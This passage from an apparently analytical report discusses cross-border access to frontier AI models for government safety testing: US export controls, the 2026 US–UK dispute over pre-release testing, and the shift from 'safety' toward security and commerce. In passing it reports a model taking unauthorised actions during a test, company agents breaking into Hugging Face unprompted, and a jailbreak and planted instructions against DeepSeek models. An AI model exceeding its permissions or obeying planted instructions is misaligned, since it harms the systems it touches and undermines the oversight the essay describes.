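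Suppose UK AISI finds that an unreleased model can break into a common type of banking software. The institute could warn Canada through these channels if its terms with the developer allow that. Canada would have no right to see the full results or try the model itself.

| Agreement | Information | Staff | Joint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK, April 2024; reaffirmed September 2025 | Capabilities and risks of models | Exchanges promised in 2025 | At least one planned in 2024 |
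| UK–Canada, May 2024; renewed October 2026 | Capabilities, risks, methods and sensitive reports | Exchanges to be explored | Coordinated tests to be explored |
| Canada–South Korea, July 2026 | Risks, methods, tools and evaluations | Not mentioned in the announcement | None announced |

Canada's agreement with South Korea is similar to its agreement with the UK, which suggests that little in the UK agreement, apart from the intelligence channels, depends on the two countries' close relationship. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes regular consultations, work on common guidelines for testing frontier models, and a shared interest in the risks of AI-generated content. Neither agreement's announcement mentions access to unreleased models.

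The EU has its own agreements with two of the other four governments. In April 2024 it agreed with the United States to start a dialogue between the AI Office and the American institute, mainly to exchange scientific information. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum with Canada, mostly about adopting AI and building infrastructure for it. Australia has done its published joint testing through the Network.

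### Two permissions

A foreign institute can examine an unreleased American model only if the developer offers access and the US government doesn't block it. When an institute is refused access, outsiders often can't tell whether the developer or the government refused.

Anthropic itself decided who would first get access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, when it introduced the model in April 2026. It gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, through Project Glasswing. UK AISI also got access, according to *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. The European Commission had to negotiate for several weeks before Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June. The two sides still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU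 systems through Mythos.

ENISA gained access to a newer version, Mythos 5, after a three-month delay. *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*, an article on the Dutch technology site Tweakers, says that both Anthropic and the US government had limited access to Mythos. The EU's new legal powers may not solve this problem. The Commission can demand access to models on the European market, but if Washington banned the export of a model, its developer could not obey both governments and would probably keep the model out of Europe.

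A company can also refuse for commercial reasons. In a letter of 4 December 2026, Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, declined to give a House of Commons committee the full version of METR's report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. She said the redacted passages could help other developers move faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Neither letter mentions any objection from the US government.

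### The American restrictions of June 2026

The US government first used its power to block foreign access on 12 June 2026, when it placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Under export controls, a company needs a licence to supply certain goods or technology to foreigners. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major case of the US applying such controls directly to AI models rather than to chips or other hardware.

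Fable and Mythos share the same underlying technology, but Fable was meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and was meant for specialists. American officials issued the order after discovering a way around the models' safeguards, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Russian by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The order applied to all foreign nationals, even those working for American AI companies. Anthropic disabled both models the same day.

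The order affected users more than British testers, who had already finished their first checks. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a few organisations that had access to both models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

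At the end of June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that it did so after a review of the national security concerns. In a letter seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards and releases, including for future models. His department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to *Anthropic Export Controls*, an article on The AZB, a small news site.

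The administration also began to influence releases without using export law. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios relied on one unnamed source and said the request was the first the government had made to an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI did limit the release.

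The US government's role in choosing who gets a model is disputed. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. But *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that Lutnick had written publicly that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company that has just lost nearly three weeks of sales to an export order also has good reason to comply with the government's next request, even if it is voluntary.

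### The dispute of September and October 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It did not give the model to UK AISI, which had been able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its tests before release.

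An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. Anthropic had said only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access at home and abroad. That statement is consistent with an American request, but also with Anthropic making its own decision and keeping the government informed.

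Later in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne about the missing model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes him as saying Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access". He added that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (Mint), though he did not claim that it could test every important model.

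On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

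The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The 17 days that UK AISI supposedly spent without access appear to be the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Nobody has said publicly when the White House made or withdrew its request, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter.

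The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the best evidence on the record that the institute had access again, but Gemini is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models or say that UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

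British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express. Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*), while Bloomberg's report, published by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, described a reversal of American policy. The government had told Parliament in January that it gave no "running commentary" on which models it tests (Parallel Parliament), so outsiders have no list of tested models to check.

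Narayan credited the outcome to talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles III hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He did not mention the April 2024 agreement, which may have helped by keeping the two institutes in regular contact, although its published terms included no procedure for Britain to challenge the request. Narayan said, when asked how long the new arrangement would last, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

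### Should American agencies go first?

The senior official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the developers are American, and the White House wants to secure US systems before partners get the models. The full argument needs four premises:

1. New models can find serious weaknesses in American systems.
2. American agencies can fix many of these weaknesses if they get the models early.
3. Letting UK AISI test the models at the same time would add to the danger.
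4. The US government may decide who goes first because the developers are American.

The first premise is well supported, partly by British evidence. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. But American reviews may not cover every dangerous model. Officials planned to review only closed models, according to unnamed sources in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. That would leave out open models, which any attacker can download. Still, the most capable models have mostly been closed, so it makes sense to start with them.

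The second premise is also plausible. eWeek's *Trump Eyes Federal Reviews for Advanced AI Models Before Launch* reports that federal officials saw early access as a chance to find flaws in government systems before adversaries do. In Britain, two government pilots used frontier AI to help find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

American and British agencies may not both have time to test a model before its release. The voluntary review under Trump's executive order of June 2026 can start up to 30 days before a wider release (Gizmodo). If American agencies went first and used all 30 days, UK AISI would get the model only when the public did. An early draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have given both countries more time.

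The third premise is the weakest. UK AISI belongs to a close intelligence ally, some of its staff come from British intelligence agencies, and it had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament). The White House can point to an incident in July, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AISI test. A person rejected the code it produced, and investigators found no real harm (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some outside cyber tests. The incident is a good reason to demand a more secure test environment but not to make the British wait, because the same test would be just as risky after an American review unless someone also fixed the controls.

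The fourth premise explains why the US government can influence the companies, but not why it should make allies wait. The Bletchley Park testing plan gave the developer's home country the lead, but it also provided for sharing results. A company's nationality is also sometimes a poor guide. The US and UK governments could both claim first access to the models of Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent company.

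The official also told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This seems to conflict with UK AISI's tests of Fable, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra before their release, unless American agencies finished with those models early enough for the British to start. In that case, the policy would concern only the order of testing, and the request in September would matter mainly because nobody had announced when the British could start.

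### Does Britain need to test before release?

The British case starts from the claim that UK AISI finds flaws developers have missed. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its staff report the gaps to the companies, which try to fix them and then report back. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had dealt with "a large number" of such weaknesses before release (Parallel Parliament). However, these accounts come from the institute and the minister responsible for it, and no public comparison shows how many of the flaws the developers or US CAISI would have found anyway.

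British officials also argue that the testing has to happen before release. Criminals can use a released model before its developer fixes it, and other institutions need time to prepare. A later test is still useful, because the developer can usually update a closed model. After UK AISI tested Mythos in April, Narayan said the government had acted on the findings, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with the Treasury and others about the threat to banks. Early access gave Britain this warning even though the government could not order Anthropic to change anything.

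American results could replace British ones only if Britain saw them. In June, Gizmodo reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told US CAISI to stop publishing its reports. His office later made the request about UK AISI. US CAISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model with UK AISI in July, so the ban was either partial or temporary. The Americans could also share results privately, and their nuclear and biological experts may find things that UK AISI would miss. But the April 2024 agreement allows such sharing without requiring it, so Britain cannot rely on it.

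Britain has to explain why it should get early access when others do not. People in Canada, Australia and the EU face the same risks from the same models, and a developer cannot reasonably host dozens of national testing teams before each release. Britain's best answer is that UK AISI has more technical staff and experience than most of its partners. That answer is stronger if the institute shares what it learns, as it can with Canada through their renewed partnership.

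The two governments' positions are easier to reconcile than their dispute suggests. The US has a reasonable argument for a short head start but not for an indefinite delay, and the UK does not need to be first. If a developer shared a model 30 days before release, American agencies could have sole access for the first 10 days and UK AISI could join them for the remaining 20. Neither government has publicly proposed such a timetable.

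### What Britain could do about its dependence

In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for a law on AI safety and security. It listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment.

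Such a law would help if a company wanted to sell a model in Britain but refused to let anyone test it. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer to any organisation outside the United States. It also could not override an American export ban. The company would obey the ban, and the regulator could only block British sales that the ban already prevented.

In July a second committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had warned that Britain could lose access to important technology "at the whim of its partners", citing the American restrictions on AI models. Its *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* asked for realistic plans to build up British AI. The government was already investing £1.1 billion in hardware and £500 million in British AI companies. A successful British frontier developer would give UK AISI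 at least one model that the US government could not easily withhold, but the institute would still need to test the American models that people in Britain use.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making UK AISI less dependent on early access to models. The institute could help British testing companies become trusted suppliers, and research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Much of this work needs no permission from the US government or American AI companies. But if the institute gave up testing before release, it would learn what a dangerous new model can do no earlier than the people who might misuse it.

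## Safety, security and commerce as competing aims

In the dispute over early access, the White House wanted to protect US computer systems, British officials wanted to find dangerous flaws before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to sell their products. Because all of them could call their aim "AI safety", the phrase hides their disagreements about what testing is for.

### Three questions about one model

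Officials who discuss a new model are usually asking one of three questions:

- Could the system cause severe harm, whether or not anyone means it to? This is the safety agenda.
- Could an adversary exploit it, by misusing it, stealing it or hiding something in it? This is the security agenda.
- Will our companies and our economy gain from it? This is the commercial agenda.

Some people use "safety" more broadly to also cover misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society, as in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

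The three agendas often support the same decision. A developer that guards its model's weights against thieves stops criminals from stripping out the safeguards, denies the technology to hostile states and protects its own most valuable property. Other decisions divide them:

| Decision | Safety | Security | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell all partner governments how a model helps with cyberattacks | For, because they all face the same attacks | Against, because the details could leak | Usually against, because customers may be alarmed |
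| Publish a powerful model's weights | Against, because nobody can recall them | Divided: enemies get the model, but allies may otherwise depend on a Chinese one | For, if the company earns money in other ways |
| Stop training after an agent escapes from a test | For | Divided: the danger stops, but a rival state may catch up | Against, unless customers would lose confidence |
| Ban exports of a model | Little effect on accidents at home | For | Against |

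Of the three aims, safety and security are the easiest to confuse. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without any adversary telling them to. A security agency that plans every test around what an attacker might ask for could miss that kind of danger.

Concern about security can also be a reason to develop AI faster. An official who believes that China is months away from building the same model may accept more risk at home to stay ahead. Whether that is wise depends mainly on why the model is dangerous. Building it first helps if the danger comes from who controls it, but if developers cannot reliably control it at all, building it faster only brings an accident sooner.

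### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The summits' names roughly reflect the change in emphasis. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit, France the AI Action Summit and India the AI Impact Summit. The Swiss government has given the Geneva summit the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

Swiss officials studied the earlier summits when deciding whether to host one. In a June 2025 discussion paper, released with other documents as *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), the Swiss communications and foreign ministries (UVEK and EDA) wrote that the Bletchley Park summit had emphasised safety risks. They wrote that the hosts in Paris concentrated on using AI in the public interest and on presenting France as an innovative technology centre.

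JD Vance, the US vice president, made the change explicit in his speech in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He made four main points:

1. American AI should remain the best in the world and the preferred partner for other countries.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
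3. AI should be free of ideological bias, and American AI should not become a tool of censorship.
4. AI should create jobs for American workers.

Vance did not dismiss every safety concern, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules because the rules hurt smaller competitors. That objection is weaker against laws like California's, which largely spare small firms.

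The Swiss ministries recalled that the speech had provoked reactions around the world, and described the governments in Paris as outbidding one another with investment promises worth hundreds of billions. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. He presented it as France's equivalent of Stargate, an American plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

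Pledges at the New Delhi summit a year later were similar in size. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion, with about $20 billion more for young technology companies. Most of the infrastructure money was to come from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, which pledged about $110 billion and $100 billion.

France's €109 billion of investment alone is roughly ten thousand times the $11 million or so that governments and foundations pledged for research on synthetic content when the Network began. The comparison overstates the difference in priorities, because a data centre costs far more than a test and companies will pay for most of the building. Many of the investment pledges also run over several years, and some may repeat earlier plans. Still, a president who can announce that much investment at a summit has a strong reason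 not to focus on catastrophic risks there.

### Three bodies change their names

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was being renamed the AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* notes that this was three days after the Paris summit.

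In a letter to a parliamentary committee, published as UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people deliberately using AI to do harm. He added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

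The government insisted that little else would change. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on", and told Computer Weekly that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said much the same in DIGIT. They were mostly right, but excluding bias did narrow the remit, because the government had given biased output as an example of the social harms to test for when it introduced the institute in 2023.

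The UK government's press release for the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, introduced both a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government was seeking economic help from a company whose models its own institute tests. Both the agreement and the testing give the government reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, though this does not prove that the testers were lenient.

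Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted the institute's new name as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would pursue innovation without the burden of regulation. It also reported that the institute would drop the risks of AI to focus on cybersecurity and crime. The second claim is overstated, since cyberattacks and weapons are among the most serious risks of AI. The AI Security Institute still describes its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", without limiting them to security.

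The American renaming was a sharper break than the British one, which Kyle had presented as a clearer label for existing work. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a correction of his predecessors' mistakes, arguing that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre would evaluate commercial systems, help to improve them and make sure that they met national security standards.

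The Network changed its name that December, after its members met in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for testing to keep up with the technology. The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name. The trade publication MLex drew attention to the omission in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). A simpler explanation is that the old name no longer fitted, because the two best-known members had already stopped calling themselves safety institutes.

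### Did commerce displace safety?

Critics who see these changes as a retreat are making an argument with three premises:

1. Governments took "safety" out of the names of their summits and institutes.
2. They took severe risks off the summits' agenda.
3. The institutes did less work on severe risks.

They conclude that commercial interests displaced safety.

The first premise is largely true, although Canada has kept the word "safety" in its institute's name. A new name is weak evidence by itself, because a government can rename an institute without changing its work. The second premise is also well supported, since the governments at Bletchley Park wrote of catastrophic harm, while the Paris and New Delhi texts describe no severe risk from advanced models.

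The third premise matters most, and the evidence for it is much poorer:

| Measure | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI: money | £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute | About £66 million a year |
| UK AISI: technical staff | More than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 |
| US CAISI: budget | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year |
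| US CAISI: companies with testing agreements | Two in August 2024 | Five in 2026 |
| Joint reports by both institutes on named models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both American | Kimi K3, a Chinese model |
| The Network: joint exercises | Three | None known, but shared guidance on testing |

UK AISI has grown, and its later work does not suggest that its staff moved from studying accidents to studying crime. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with the Canadian institute as one of the partners. In December 2025 UK AISI published a report on trends in frontier AI that covered self-replication, which is a safety question even when no criminal is involved. The report also covered people's emotional reliance on chatbots, so the institute had not stopped studying social harms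 either.

The American record is more mixed. US CAISI's budget did not visibly shrink, and more companies agreed to let it test their models. But the work changed, at least on paper. Wired reported in March 2025, before the renaming, that NIST had told outside researchers working with the institute to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their list of skills. NIST also asked them to put more weight on reducing "ideological bias" and on economic competitiveness.

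US CAISI has also published more about Chinese models than about American ones. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models combined safety, security and commercial aims. On safety, the testers found that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to comply with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On security, they found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker. They also compared the models' prices and popularity, which are more relevant to commerce than to safety or security.

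A government can commission a comparison of American and foreign models and get accurate measurements, but there is a risk that it will publish them selectively. If US CAISI found a weakness in an American model as serious as one it had published about a foreign model, it could report it privately to the company, and allies might never hear of it. Private reporting can be good practice because it gives the company time to fix the fault. But readers who see only the published work would get a misleading picture of whose models are dangerous.

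The decline in the Network's joint testing fits the third premise better than the British figures do. But the members spent that time on guidance that any evaluator can use to test for severe harms, and the third exercise ended months before the Network changed its name.

I think the critics' conclusion is right about the summits but wrong about UK AISI. The American case lies in between, and security gained at least as much there as commerce did. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models, which it would not have done if it cared only about commerce.

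### What defenders of the change reply

Many ministers deny that these aims conflict. They argue that hospitals, banks and public offices will adopt AI only if they trust it, and that nobody should trust a product that only its maker has tested. A government that wants economic growth therefore has a reason to pay for independent tests. Kyle made this argument when he renamed the British institute, saying that the prosperity he hoped for was impossible "unless we can mitigate the risks", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the Geneva summit, said in July 2026 that responsible innovation and technological progress reinforce each other, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

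Commercial interest is a good reason to test for the things buyers care about. A hospital will pay to find out whether a model gives wrong doses, but it has much less reason to pay to find out whether the same model could help a stranger attack a power station. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and markets tend to provide too little protection against it. People can also trust a product that does not deserve it, so a government that measures success by adoption may settle for public confidence without much testing.

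A more tactical defence is that the narrower focus on security kept the United States involved. The Trump administration was hostile to the language of AI safety. Before the Paris summit, Reuters reported that the American delegation would not include anyone from the US institute, and it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Its supporters may have saved the testers, their agreements with companies and their links with Britain by giving the institute a name and a mission that the new administration liked.

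Britain may have renamed its institute to keep American support. There is some evidence for this, since the institute went on testing for severe dangers and the two governments recommitted to their partnership in September 2025. But the British government never publicly gave this reason, so it remains a guess. The benefits were also limited. The United States did not take part in two of the Network's three exercises, did not back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and asked companies to keep models from UK AISI that September. It is unclear what would have happened under the old names. If the alternative was no American institute at all, even this unreliable cooperation was worth changing the names.

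Other defenders think the early summits had the wrong priorities. The hosts at Bletchley Park focused mostly on dangers that had not yet happened, while people were already losing money to fraud and many governments worried more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. Ministers from countries with few data centres might reasonably question the value of attending a meeting about models that nobody in their countries can build. India's broader agenda included topics these ministers could discuss, such as testing in more languages.

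The wider agenda did not immediately attract the poorer countries it was meant for. The Swiss ministries noted that, apart from India, few representatives from these countries attended the Paris summit either. Many more governments endorsed the final text in New Delhi. Switzerland intends to keep poorer countries' interests on the agenda, and Rösti has said that developing countries' participation in AI will be one of the Geneva summit's themes, according to Swissinfo's *Le sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*.

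This defence explains why governments added new subjects, but not why they dropped severe risks. A two-day summit could produce a statement with a paragraph on biological weapons as well as one on translation. Severe risks also concern poorer countries, since a country with few cybersecurity specialists may suffer more from an AI-assisted attack than the country that built the model.

### Developers ask for a slower pace

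In September 2026 several heads of AI companies upset the usual division between cautious officials and impatient firms. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies.
2. Companies coordinate the pace at which they make progress.
3. Governments cooperate worldwide.

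Anthropic committed to the first step alone. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reported that Altman agreed and promised to match this commitment at OpenAI, and that Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

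After the July incident, these calls made it harder to describe severe risk as a worry of outsiders who do not understand the technology. They also weakened the claim that safety and commerce always conflict, because a company that fears an accident but will not pause alone has a commercial interest in a rule that slows everyone.

That same interest is a reason for suspicion. Vance had warned in Paris about large companies that ask for regulation, and leading developers would benefit if the pace slowed while they were ahead. Their first step is the easiest to take seriously because it requires the companies to give up some secrecy and gives their rivals nothing. The second would benefit them more directly and, like any agreement between rivals to hold back products, it raises problems under competition law.

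Politicians drew opposite conclusions from the developers' change of position. Rösti took the firms' restraint as evidence that governments could do less. A few days after Amodei's essay, he told a technology forum in Bern that companies should set most of the rules themselves. He then told Blick that the big American firms' choice to slow down was a good sign, because a company whose product causes serious damage also ruins its reputation (Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026)).

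An equally plausible reading is that companies' concern for their reputations has not been enough, if they need each other's agreement before they can slow down. Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the upper house of the Swiss parliament, criticised his government's approach that week. The full headline of his column in *IA* describes it as "minimal regulation, maximum danger" (Hurni, 2026). The disagreement soon extended to the plans for the next summit.

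### Geneva 2027

The Swiss government set out its plans in the summer of 2026, before the developers' calls. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, the government chose two priorities: AI as a driver of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development of AI. It put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying them out.

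According to cash.ch's report from the Bern forum, Rösti's first priority was to show that Switzerland was an attractive place for AI companies, and his second was to make progress on international cooperation. He favoured as little regulation as possible, partly because strict rules could keep companies away. Watson's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* reports that he thought the UN should propose a minimal form of governance and that the industry should certify companies that follow good practice.

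Rösti also argued that Switzerland's direct democracy could absorb risks without heavy regulation. Swiss voters can force a referendum on a law they dislike, but most of the severe risk comes from how companies in California train their next models, and Swiss voters have no vote on that.

The Swiss summit's budget is about 6 million francs. The Swiss ministries estimated that Britain had spent about 43 million on Bletchley Park and France about 11 million on Paris. To save money, Switzerland is inviting mainly ministers rather than presidents and prime ministers, who would need much more protection. The ministries accepted that leaders attract more attention. For technical work on severe risks, a meeting of ministers may be no worse, since ministers in Seoul wrote the most precise account of those risks.

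A draft budget from December 2025 set aside 575,000 francs for communication and visibility and 85,000 for meetings of the working groups that prepare the substance. These figures understate the resources going to substance, because the budget leaves out the civil servants who do most of that work. Still, the emphasis on visibility is consistent with the official papers, which list Swiss excellence in AI first among their aims.

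Sponsors will cover part of the cost of the Geneva summit. Under the packages the organisers drafted, a company paying at least 250,000 francs could have a speaker in the official programme, six tickets and two places at a dinner for senior guests. The government says in PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* that money will buy no influence over the agenda or the political results. A speaking slot would still give a sponsor the chance to address the people who will write the declaration, and a small charity is unlikely to be able to afford one.

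On 2 October, members of all six parliamentary groups in Switzerland's lower house said that being a good host was not enough. They wanted the country to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party added security to the group's safety demand by pointing to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, Swissinfo reported in *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

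They submitted the demand as motions, which instruct the Swiss government to act if both houses of parliament pass them. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, the motions would have the government:

- work actively in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what the models can do and their effects;
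- support an international network that provides shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification;
- strengthen Swiss projects on technical infrastructure.

In November the government said it was ready to accept the motions but gave no reason. The lower house still had to vote on them. One of the sponsors, Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, wrote in a column for Inside IT that the government had hesitated at first and then "developed an appetite". Andrey has an interest in presenting his motions as a success, but the government's decision supports his account.

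Andrey took ministers' argument about trust further. He wants to replace "Bridging Innovation and Trust" with "Innovation through Trust", because he argues that innovation requires trust and trust requires independent measurement. He suggested that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity could do for AI what the Spiez Laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. This would give Rösti what he wants for the Swiss economy, because companies would have a reason to bring their models to Switzerland for testing, and it would also leave someone responsible for looking for severe harm.

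That same month the government opposed a motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues, who wanted it to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement on severe AI risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shared their concern. It was apparently willing to work for minimum standards but not to commit in advance to a treaty.

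This may be less of a reversal than it looks, because a minister can support a few strict standards for the handful of developers who build the most capable models and still oppose broad rules for everyone else. Whether Rösti does so will depend on the declaration Switzerland drafts. If officials settle most of it in advance, as they did for New Delhi, supporters of the motions will have to win the argument before the ministers arrive in June.

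## A small group of allies or a worldwide body

Before governments can agree on minimum standards in Geneva, they have to decide whose agreement they need. They could work in a small group of states that can test frontier models and trust one another with the results, or in a forum that any government may join.

A small group can work faster and keep secrets more easily. A few dozen specialists can agree on a method, and they will speak more freely about how a model could help someone build a weapon when they know everyone present. A worldwide body has more legitimacy because the governments that must follow a rule can help shape it. It also has more reach, since a small group's rules do nothing about developers in countries that haven't accepted them.

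Larger groups find it harder to agree on a text. Suppose each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting a sentence about severe risk. The chance that all of them accept it is about 60% for ten governments, 23% for the 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park, and 1% for the 89 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration. Real governments persuade and copy one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why the hosts in New Delhi ended up with a text that never mentions risk.

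| Forum | Who belongs | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests and shared guidance | China, India and most other countries have no say |
| G7 | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | Quick political agreement, such as the 2023 code of conduct | Can do little that Washington opposes |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Brings the US, China and India together | Needs consensus among rivals |
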